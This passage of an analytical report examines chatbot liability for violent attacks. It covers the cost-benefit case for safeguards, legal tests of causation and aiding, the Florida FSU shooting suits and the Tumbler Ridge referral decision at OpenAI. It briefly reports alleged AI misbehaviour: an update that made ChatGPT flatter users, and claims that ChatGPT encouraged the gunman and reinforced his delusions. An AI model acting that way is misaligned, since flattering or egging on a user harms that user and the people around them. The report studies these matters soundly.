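| Add safeguards | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Add none | $500 million | $0 | $150 million |

A developer with these figures should act even though the model is probably harmless, because a miss would do much more damage than a false alarm. The developer should not wait until the probability that the model is harmful reaches 95%.

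The result depends heavily on H. If H were ten times smaller, safeguards would not be worthwhile unless uplift was certain. If it were ten times larger, a 1% probability of uplift would justify them. Even the middle half of the outbreak forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute varied 200-fold. People who agree about the evidence of uplift may therefore disagree about safeguards because they expect different amounts of harm.

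The drawbacks of safeguards also affect when a developer should act. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5's safeguards are stricter than would be ideal and sometimes block harmless requests. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. A more accurate filter justifies acting on weaker evidence. In the example, cutting wrongly blocked requests from three million to one million would lower the break-even probability from 10% to 6%.

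The calculation also changes if a developer counts only its own losses. If the company would bear 5% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would have only $25 million at stake. It would then not spend even the $20 million running cost unless the probability of uplift was at least 80%.

### Who has to prove what

If a developer adds safeguards unless it can rule out danger, whoever wants to release the model without them has to produce the evidence. If it adds them only after someone has demonstrated danger, the burden is on whoever wants the safeguards. The choice of policy affects which studies get done, because a small trial will usually find no significant uplift even if there is some. If safeguards require proof of danger, that result leaves the model without them, and the developer has little reason to pay for a better trial. If the developer has to rule out danger, a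 weak trial isn't enough, so a company that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards has a reason to fund a strong one.

Critics of precaution can object that it restricts science because of a danger nobody has demonstrated. Much of the burden falls on virologists and chemists, whose ordinary questions can look like an attacker's. The case for precaution may also be unfalsifiable, because no test result could justify lifting the restrictions if high scores count as a warning and low scores count as a failure to elicit the model's best performance. Anthropic's policy is open to this objection because it promises to keep its CB-1 protections "equally or more robust" over time and doesn't specify a result that would justify relaxing them.

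A strong enough trial could justify removing safeguards if it found no effect. Suppose the developer in the example starts with a 30% probability of dangerous uplift, defined as a doubling of novices' odds of success. Active Site's trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect that large. If a similar trial, with a 5% false-positive rate, detected no effect, the probability would fall only to about 22%, and the safeguards would still be worthwhile. If the trial had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the same result would lower the probability to about 8%, and the developer could remove the safeguards. A developer can therefore answer the objection by committing in advance to a result that would change its mind and funding a study that could produce it.

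The opposite criticism is that waiting for proof means acting too late. METR suggests that recent classifiers probably took months to build. Suppose the developer in the example spends a year on a trial and then six months building safeguards. Over those 18 months, safeguards would have prevented an expected $225 million in harm and cost $75 million to run. METR therefore recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgent, which also gives developers time to reduce false alarms.

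METR also proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, and using them to check the faster tests. This works only if the developer can still add safeguards after release, so an open model needs stronger evidence of safety beforehand.

If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can add safeguards first and keep them in place during the trial. In the example, a perfectly accurate trial would have a 70% chance of showing that the safeguards were unnecessary. Removing them would save $50 million a year, so the expected saving is $35 million a year. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million. Even a much less accurate trial could be worth paying for, provided its evidence was strong enough to change the decision.

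## How do courts decide whether a chatbot's answers assisted an attack?

After an attack, a court decides whether a model's output legally caused or assisted that particular harm. This differs from a developer's assessment before release, which estimates how much the model might help everyone who could misuse it. A chatbot could have caused a death even if it gives attackers no extra ability on average, and its developer might not be liable for any attack even if the chatbot makes attacks more likely overall.

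Victims in the United States can try to show that a company was negligent or that it aided the attacker. Negligence doesn't require intent to harm, but the victim must prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without the company's carelessness. Aiding requires much more proof of what the company knew or intended, but the company can be liable even if the attack would have succeeded without its help.

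### Causing one death

Conduct is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This resembles uplift, but uplift is a change in probability over many attempts, while a court must decide about a single event. In a civil case, the victim has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the chatbot's answers.

Florida applies this rule strictly. In *Gooding v. University Hospital Building* (1984), the state's Supreme Court rejected a claim that negligent care had deprived a patient of his chance of survival, because his family had not shown that proper care would have given him a better-than-even chance.

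The share of successful attackers who would have failed without the model, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, exceeds one half only if the risk ratio, p₁/p₀, is above 2. A federal appeals court applied the same arithmetic to a morning sickness drug in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1995. It required evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects, unless the families suing had other evidence about their own cases.

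The victim of a shooting can rarely meet that standard by showing only that the model made the attacker more capable. If 80% of attackers would succeed without the model, at most one successful attacker in five needed it. The victim would have to rely on evidence about the particular attacker, such as a change he made to his plan after reading an answer, or show that he would not have attacked at all without the model.

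But-for cause can also exist without uplift. Suppose an answer leads an attacker to arrive an hour later, and he kills as many people as he would have otherwise. The uplift is zero, but he kills different people, who would have lived without the answer. Courts exclude some such cases as coincidence. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding tram, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the speeding wasn't a legal cause of the accident, because it had only happened to put the tram under the tree. A court would find it harder to dismiss advice as a coincidence if the attacker had sought it in order to do more harm.

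In a negligence case, the court compares what the company did with what a careful company would have done, so the baseline is usually a safer chatbot rather than no chatbot. As an invented example, suppose an attack had an 80% chance of happening with the chatbot as it was, 78% if the chatbot had refused to answer, and 30% if it had alerted a person who called the police. Refusing would have prevented only 2.5% of such attacks, while alerting someone would have prevented 62.5%. The company can reasonably answer the complaint that the chatbot should have refused by arguing that the attacker could have found the same facts elsewhere, but that argument doesn't address the complaint that somebody should have been alerted.

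### Substantial factors and other people's crimes

Some courts ask whether conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a trivial one. This test helps when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, because neither fire would count as a cause under a but-for test. A search engine that an attacker never used contributed nothing to the harm, so it isn't comparable to a second fire.

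In her *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, Vandana Joshi repeatedly calls ChatGPT a "substantial factor" in the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba. Florida's standard jury instruction on negligence requires both a substantial contribution and but-for cause, so she may still have to prove that he would have lived had it not been for ChatGPT.

*Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned a man who died after taking heroin and several other drugs. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to his death, but they couldn't say that he would have lived without it. The Supreme Court held that this testimony was not enough to convict the dealer of causing the death.

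A negligence claim also requires foreseeability, meaning that a reasonable company could have expected this kind of harm. Foreseeability depends on what the company could have known beforehand, so a small uplift that the company had measured might meet the requirement even if a large one that nobody could have predicted would not.

Someone else's crime can break the legal connection between a company's conduct and the harm, but usually not if the crime was foreseeable. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a man it knew was drunk, who then shot his former girlfriend. Uplift experiments don't test whether a crime was foreseeable.

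### Help that was not decisive

The law of aiding and abetting is less demanding about causation. In *State v. Tally* (1894), an Alabama judge told a telegraph operator not to deliver a message warning a man that people were coming to kill him. The state's Supreme Court ruled that help is enough if it "facilitated a result that would have transpired without it". Under that rule, a person can be an accomplice even if p₁ equals p₀, as long as the help made the crime easier.

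The best-known American case about written instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A contract killer had followed a murder manual, and relatives of his three victims sued its publisher. To get a quick ruling on free speech, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and had assisted this killer. The federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar a claim for aiding and abetting. It thought a jury could have inferred the intent even without the concession. But it warned that in other cases it might not be enough that a publisher knew, or could have foreseen, that someone could misuse the information.

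Selling the manual openly by mail order didn't protect Paladin. But the case is an awkward precedent for suing a chatbot developer, because Paladin sold a book about how to commit murder, while OpenAI sells a general assistant that it says it trains not to enable violence. Paladin settled in 1999, before any jury had considered how much the book had helped.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. The federal statute they sued under covers anyone who aids an act of terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The companies knew that the group used their platforms, but the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the claim because the family hadn't plausibly alleged that they had consciously and culpably taken part in this attack. In 2025, the Court used similar reasoning to dismiss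 Mexico's suit against American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels.

The Court in *Taamneh* drew on six factors from an older case: the nature of the act, the amount and duration of the help, and the helper's presence, state of mind and relationship with the attacker. Courts weigh these factors without a numerical score, and stronger evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker evidence of help. A chatbot differs from the platforms in *Taamneh* because it writes answers for one user, possibly over months and just before an attack. A court could therefore find more help, greater presence and a longer duration. The victim would still have difficulty proving the developer's state of mind if no employee had read the conversation.

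The courts in *Rice* and *Taamneh* did not test how much the help mattered. Paladin had conceded that it assisted the killer, and the Supreme Court decided *Taamneh* based on the family's written allegations.

### Urging, teaching and collecting

Courts apply a separate test to speech that urges people to commit crimes. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish such speech only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. Whether the information was already public doesn't matter under this test, because a speaker can incite a crowd without telling it any facts. A chatbot's factual answer rarely amounts to incitement, and even if an answer encouraged a crime, a court would have to decide whose intention it expressed.

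A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach people how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction. The teacher must intend that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence, or know that the particular recipient intends to. Prosecutors don't have to prove that an attack took place or that the teaching was useful. The statute has no exception for information that is already public, although a defendant might cite its availability as evidence of an innocent purpose. It would not cover advice about ordinary handguns.

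Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, British juries decide whether information is "likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Collecting or possessing such information, or viewing it online, is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse. In *R v K* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that the information must be of practical assistance, so material that only encourages terrorism doesn't count. The House of Lords added in *R v G* (2009) that the information must by its nature call for an explanation. This excludes information that many people use for everyday purposes, even if a terrorist could use it.

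The exclusion of everyday information is only a rough baseline. A technical manual can qualify even if anyone can download it, and the jury doesn't compare it with what the defendant would otherwise have found. The defendant doesn't need a terrorist purpose either. One of the men in *R v G* was a prisoner with schizophrenia who said he had collected the material to annoy the prison staff, and the Lords did not accept this as a reasonable excuse. Section 58 would normally apply to a chatbot's user rather than its developer, because it punishes the person who collects or views the information.

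| Test | State of mind | Must the help have changed the outcome? | Effect of public availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness | Yes, more likely than not | Helps the defence if the attacker would have looked elsewhere |
| Aiding and abetting | Knowledge or intent, depending on the law | No, but it must have helped | May make the help seem less substantial |
| Incitement | Intent to produce imminent crime | No, but a crime must be likely | None |
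| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Intent, or knowledge of the recipient's intent | No | No exception, but possible evidence of innocent purpose |
| Section 58 | Knowledge of the kind of information held | No | Excludes only everyday information |

### The Florida lawsuits

Joshi sued several OpenAI companies and Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman, in the federal court for the Northern District of Florida on 10 May 2026. Gold (2026) reported in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* that Ikner had pleaded not guilty and that his trial was due to begin in October.

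Joshi's claims against OpenAI include negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She alleges that ChatGPT helped Ikner prepare, reinforced his delusions and never sent the conversations to a human reviewer, although their combined content would have alarmed "any thinking human". She says OpenAI could have used better filters, detected risk over a whole conversation, sent more cases to human reviewers or delayed releases for more testing. OpenAI denies responsibility.

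Some of the allegations fit the causal claim better than others. ChatGPT allegedly answered questions about two guns, one of which, by Joshi's own account, failed to fire. Answers about that gun can't have caused Chabba's death by making the gun easier to use, though they might still have encouraged the attack. Joshi also criticises the testing of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, which came out the day before the shooting, after most of the conversations. She cites an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, but OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025, eight days after the attack. The update may be evidence of how the company tested its products, but it can't have influenced Ikner.

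Joshi argues that OpenAI should have warned the public, and that warnings would have led users, bystanders, the police or OpenAI itself to intervene earlier. One weakness of this claim is that a label on the product would hardly have stopped a person who wanted to commit murder, and perhaps nobody else saw his conversations.

Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins filed further suits in the same federal court in July. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) and Askins's complaint of the same title both allege that ChatGPT assisted and encouraged the attack. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued in August, as Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*. Families of the victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have also sued OpenAI.

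In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Florida claims, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI moved in late November to dismiss those too, arguing that established law doesn't recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). No ruling on the second motion appears to be public.

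### Public facts and someone else's crime

In October, OpenAI argued in response to three of the suits that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). This argument combines two defences. If the facts were public, the attacker might have found them anyway, so the answers may not be a but-for cause of the attack. And if he alone decided to kill, his crime may break the legal connection between the answers and the killing.

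Neither defence is complete. The first works only if Ikner would have looked for the same information elsewhere. The crime breaks the causal connection only if it was unforeseeable, and Joshi argues that it was foreseeable from what Ikner had told the chatbot. She also alleges that the chatbot encouraged him, which a public source of facts might not have done.

Joshi's argument about human review avoids the public-information defence but depends on a duty to act. American law generally doesn't require people to prevent someone else's crime or warn of it unless they have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to impose a duty to warn even on a psychiatrist, although the legislature later required psychiatrists to report certain threats to the police. Joshi argues that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty when it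 promised to develop AI safely for all of humanity. If courts accepted this argument, companies that publicly promise safety could face more liability than those that don't.

### Is ChatGPT a product, and are its answers speech?

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT isn't a product. This matters because strict liability for defective products doesn't require proof of carelessness. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a reference book to choose wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that product liability doesn't extend to the ideas in a book. Joshi responds by describing defects in ChatGPT's design, such as poor risk detection, rather than errors in its information. Even if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, her ordinary negligence claim could survive, because companies can also be liable for careless services.

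Character Technologies used similar defences in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a boy who killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots. Slides from George Mason University quote the company's motion, which argued that the First Amendment bars claims over harmful speech and that product liability doesn't apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas". Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds. She was not ready at that stage to decide that the chatbot's output was speech, and she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

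The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) calls assembling words into intelligible messages "the essence of speech", whatever technology produces them. This seems right about users' interest in receiving information, but it wouldn't protect everything a chatbot produces, since *Rice* allowed a claim over a printed book, which was undoubtedly speech. Conway's ruling doesn't bind the court hearing the shooting cases. A widow has also argued there that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026).

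Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for content supplied by others, poses a related difficulty for the plaintiffs. Joshi argues in advance that it doesn't apply because OpenAI helps create ChatGPT's answers. That argument against immunity is strong, but it also makes the answers look more like OpenAI's own speech. Her emphasis on design partly avoids this problem, since failing to pass a conversation to a human reviewer isn't an opinion or a message.

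### Florida's own cases

Florida prosecutors began a criminal investigation into OpenAI after reading the chat logs. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office cites the state's law on accomplices, which treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as being as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges.

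That comparison assumes intent, the most difficult element of the case. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, an accomplice must have consciously intended the crime to take place. A librarian who answered the same questions without suspecting anything would not be guilty. Prosecutors may have to show that people at OpenAI had this intent, since it is unclear what it would mean for ChatGPT to have it.

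Investigators demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats and on cooperating with police, along with its organisational charts and public statements. These records could show what the company knew about dangerous users and who was responsible for dealing with them. They would show little about how much the chatbot's answers helped the attacker, and the published list of demands includes no tests of the model's capabilities.

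On 1 June, the state also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The suit covers alleged dangers to children as well as the shooting. The state could win without showing that ChatGPT made any difference to the attack, for example by proving that the company deceived consumers about safety.

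### What an uplift study could prove

If any of the federal cases reaches trial, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence will determine which experts the jury hears. The side calling an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it produces errors, and how widely specialists accept it.

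A randomised trial like Active Site's could meet many of these requirements. Expert grades for attack plans are easier to challenge, because published studies often don't report how closely the graders agreed.

A reliable study may still have little bearing on the case. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts based their conclusions about a man's lung cancer partly on tests in which infant mice received massive doses of a chemical, and the Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to reject those conclusions. A judge might likewise reject conclusions about a student accused of a shooting if they rest on a study of volunteers growing cells in a laboratory. No existing uplift trial measures a chatbot's effect on someone's decision to kill.

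The evidence would be more relevant if a biological attack led to a lawsuit, but lawyers could easily misuse the numbers. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 both appear to meet the doubling that courts have asked for, but neither is a ratio of success rates. Active Site's pooled risk ratio of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, and it implies that about 30% of successful novices needed the model. That share is below the one half that a doubling would imply, but the interval around the ratio includes values above 2.

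A defendant could not use such an uncertain result to prove that models don't help. But the victim has the burden of proof in a civil case, so an inconclusive study usually favours the defendant. (A developer that has to rule out danger before release faces the opposite burden.)

Uplift studies could be more useful for proving what a company knew. If a company's own tests had shown before release that its model greatly helped novices, a victim could use them as evidence that the harm was foreseeable, even if they were weak evidence about one attacker. The date of the tests would be critical. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested chatbots in late 2025, so its results can't show what OpenAI knew before the Florida shooting in April 2025.

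An expert could also test the individual case by giving a team the attacker's questions, without the chatbot's answers, and having them look for the information with the search tools available at the time. Specialists would then compare the team's findings with the chatbot's answers, without knowing which were which. This would test the claim that the information was easy to find, but not whether the attacker would have kept looking without the chatbot. The old search results or the original model might also no longer be available.

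### Full logs and hindsight

Courts can obtain evidence that researchers rarely see. In a civil case, plaintiffs can use discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to request chatbot conversations and the developer's internal tests, safety alerts and staff messages. A judge can keep dangerous material confidential while experts for both sides examine it. Lawyers can question each expert about assumptions that a published summary might leave out.

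Full logs matter because a few striking messages can mislead. Orlando Weekly reports that the Florida Phoenix, a news outlet, reviewed 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, from March 2024 until minutes before the shooting. If a lawyer showed a jury 200 of them, the jury would see about 1.5% of the exchange. The other side could search the rest for earlier signs of a plan, answers that Ikner ignored, or attempts by the chatbot to refer him to support.

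Discovery can reach other users' conversations. In a copyright case in late 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A similar sample could show how unusual an attacker's questions were, which is relevant to whether the company should have recognised the danger. It couldn't serve as a control group, because nobody would know which of the anonymous users went on to commit violence, or who would have done so without the chatbot.

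None of this happens if the judge dismisses the case first. On a motion to dismiss, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. If OpenAI wins at this stage because it had no duty to act, the court will not have examined whether its answers made a difference.

If a case reaches a jury, the jurors will know that an attack followed the conversations. Kamin and Rachlinski tested how such knowledge affects judgment in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They told others that a flood had happened, and 57% judged the city negligent for not taking the same precaution. An instruction warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

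Hindsight may distort how people read chat logs. A question that looked like curiosity when the user asked it can look like preparation to someone who knows about the attack. That knowledge makes the attack seem more foreseeable and can make an answer seem more important to the plan than it was. An expert could reduce the problem by mixing the attacker's conversations with similar ones from other users and asking threat specialists to assess them all without knowing the outcomes. The opposing side could still dispute the choice of comparison conversations.

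The rules of evidence limit one form of hindsight. Under Rule 407, plaintiffs can't use safeguards added after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective or that the company was negligent. They can use them to show that a safeguard was feasible, if the company disputes that. Without this rule, a company might delay a useful safeguard for fear of seeming to admit fault. The rule could apply to measures that Gold reports OpenAI described in April 2026, which included work on training ChatGPT to recognise planning for real-world violence and having human reviewers check flagged accounts.

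Jurors who find but-for cause have decided only that the chatbot more likely than not made the difference. They don't have to say whether the probability was 51% or 99%, and a general verdict for the company may not show whether they doubted causation, foreseeability or carelessness.

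## Who decides whether a user's conversation is dangerous?

A company deciding whether to alert someone about a user has to judge the person rather than its chatbot's answers, and the two judgements can conflict. Somebody planning a murder might ask for directions to a building, and an uplift test would pass that conversation because a correct answer helps no more than a map. The same test might fail the conversation of a harmless novelist who asks for details that a chatbot should refuse to give anyone.

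A reviewer judging whether a user is dangerous has to read the user's messages, which sometimes span months, and decide whether the user means what they wrote. A joke, a story, a fantasy and a plan can look much the same in a few lines of text. Grading a model's answer is a different task, for which an expert needs to know whether the answer is correct and what else was available.

### From an automated flag to a call to the police

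OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company makes both judgements. It trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could "meaningfully enable violence", while allowing factual, historical and preventive questions. For users, the process has up to five steps:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, look for signs of danger in what users write and do.
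2. Trained reviewers read the flagged messages along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour.
3. If the user has seriously broken the rules, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the person from opening another. The user can appeal.
4. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk using structured criteria.
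5. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Most cases go no further than a ban. OpenAI's description doesn't include the structured criteria, the number of users who reach each step, or how often reviewers make mistakes.

Human reviewers who are meant to catch false alarms can also dismiss correct warnings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend was stalking her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. She also says she reported him to OpenAI in November, and the company promised to act but did nothing. Police arrested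 him in January 2026, and he was charged with offenses that included making bomb threats.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account without telling the police.

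In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that an automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered whether to refer it to the police. The company banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later told the community he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Michigan Public (2026).

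The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). British Columbia, which sued in September, alleges that OpenAI's leaders declined because the case did not meet a "higher threshold" for credible and imminent threats, as Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports.

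Thirty people who were at the school, including students and teachers, filed suits earlier that month that also include claims about who made the decision. In one complaint, quoted in Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the plaintiff alleges "on information and belief" that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, or someone under him overruled the safety team, and that Altman approved this. The phrase means that the plaintiff believes the claim but doesn't claim to know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. The statements Bond quotes don't address whether reviewers recommended a referral.

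The reviewers and the leaders could both have been right about the facts. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so a threat could have been credible without being imminent. If so, the mistake was in the rule, which required a threat to be both. Imminence is a sensible test for whether to send police immediately, but it excludes people whose plans develop over months.

British Columbia claims in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. Whether that is true depends on what the RCMP, Canada's national police force, would have found and what officers could lawfully have done. OpenAI's lawyers say that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that starting in November 2025, daily use fell from about 30 messages to about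 three. That makes it less likely that anyone could have predicted the target, but it doesn't show that the user was harmless. The full chat history remains sealed. The province puts it at more than 29,000 messages, so the two sides may be counting different things.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), published two months after the ban, said the company "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy. By February 2026, O'Leary was describing a more flexible rule, under which a case can qualify for referral even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Global News asked exactly when the changes had taken effect but got no answer.

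O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds for automated flags. Detecting returning users matters because a ban doesn't make anyone less dangerous. A ban that works also stops the company from seeing what the person writes next.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. This is weak evidence that the new rule works, because the company already knew about the attack when it said so. OpenAI could test the rule better by having reviewers apply it to a large set of old flagged accounts, including this one, without telling them what any of the users later did. This would also show how many other users OpenAI would refer to the police under the new rule.

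### Is a chatbot company like a therapist?

The best-known duty to warn comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her about two months later. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously endanger, and the case shows that telling the police may not be enough.

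The husband of a Tumbler Ridge victim invoked this duty in October 2026. OpenAI replied on 18 November that it should not have to meet the standard for psychotherapists (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). According to Infobae, OpenAI argued that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. The company also repeated its defences that the conversations are protected speech and that ChatGPT isn't a product.

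The comparison with therapists is weak for most users, because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge them, while OpenAI's employees don't read most of what its hundreds of millions of users write. The comparison is stronger for an account that trained staff have already examined for signs of violence. Even if the therapist's duty applied, it might not help the plaintiffs. A California statute now limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim, and OpenAI says none of the messages mentioned the school.

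Canadian law treats urgency more flexibly. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man had told a psychiatrist that he planned to kill prostitutes in one district of Vancouver. Canada's Supreme Court allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this, although the man had named no particular victim. The Court required the danger to be imminent but explained that the urgency could relate to some time in the future. The ruling permits a warning but doesn't require one. Lee, a lawyer, notes that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company has a duty to warn.

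The parties also disagree about where to hold the trial. OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern local policing, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province replies that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). A Canadian court would probably award much less, according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*. The judge is due to hear the question on 17 December. British Columbia has changed government, and the departing attorney general has asked the incoming premier to confirm that the province will continue its suit (CityNews, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge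 shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*).

### What trained assessors look for

Police forces, schools and employers use behavioural threat assessment to judge whether someone is likely to attack. The US Secret Service developed much of it in the 1990s from studies of people who had attacked public figures. Assessors ask whether the person is moving from a grievance towards a plan and then towards preparation, rather than whether they fit the profile of a typical attacker. They look for a fixation on a person or cause, identification with earlier attackers, hints to other people, and signs that the person sees no other way out. They also consider access to weapons, recent losses, and anything that holds the person back, such as family or treatment.

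Direct threats are a poor guide to whether someone is dangerous. The *Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (2002), by the Secret Service and the US Department of Education, examined 37 school attacks. In 81% of them, at least one other person knew the attacker was considering or planning something, but only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly. This supports OpenAI's decision to stop expecting users to spell out a target and a time. But the study covered only attackers, so it can't show how many people give similar hints and never hurt anyone.

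A chat log can show a fixation or a grievance, sometimes in more detail than a friend would hear. It seldom shows whether the user owns a gun or whether a teacher is already worried. An assessor would normally learn this by talking to people who know the user, but a company can't easily do that, so its reviewers must judge the case without much of the usual evidence.

Assessors often use structured tools, which list the factors to consider but leave the final judgement to the assessor. Agreement between assessors varies. In a 2015 study of 22 European terrorists, Meloy and colleagues reported very high average agreement (kappa) of about 0.9 for a tool called TRAP-18, but the raters were coding people who had already attacked. In a 2013 study of a workplace tool, the WAVR-21, agreement was only fair to good on the overall level of risk and poor on some individual items.

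Accuracy is harder to establish, because few of the people assessors see go on to attack, and assessors try to stop those who might. The best evidence comes from tools that predict violence in general, mostly among prisoners and psychiatric patients. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results for nearly 25,000 people. Tools for violence classified 92% of those who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but also 64% of those who did not. Of the people rated moderate or high risk, 41% became violent. No published study appears to have validated such tools on chatbot conversations.

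### Ten planners among a million users

The 41% would be far lower among ordinary chatbot users, because very few of them are violent. Suppose that 10 of a million users are planning an attack. An automated system detects 90% of planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags nine planners and about 1,000 harmless people, so only nine of about 1,009 flags are correct. In general, if b is the share of users who are planners, s the share of planners the system detects and a the share of other users it wrongly flags, then

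share of flags that are correct = s × b / [s × b + a × (1 − b)]

which here is about 0.9%. This doesn't make the flag useless. It raises the probability that a user is a planner from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112.

Suppose human reviewers escalate 90% of the planners and 5% of the harmless people they see. In the last row of the table, a tool with the error rates Fazel and colleagues found replaces the reviewers.

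| Stage | Planners | Harmless users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
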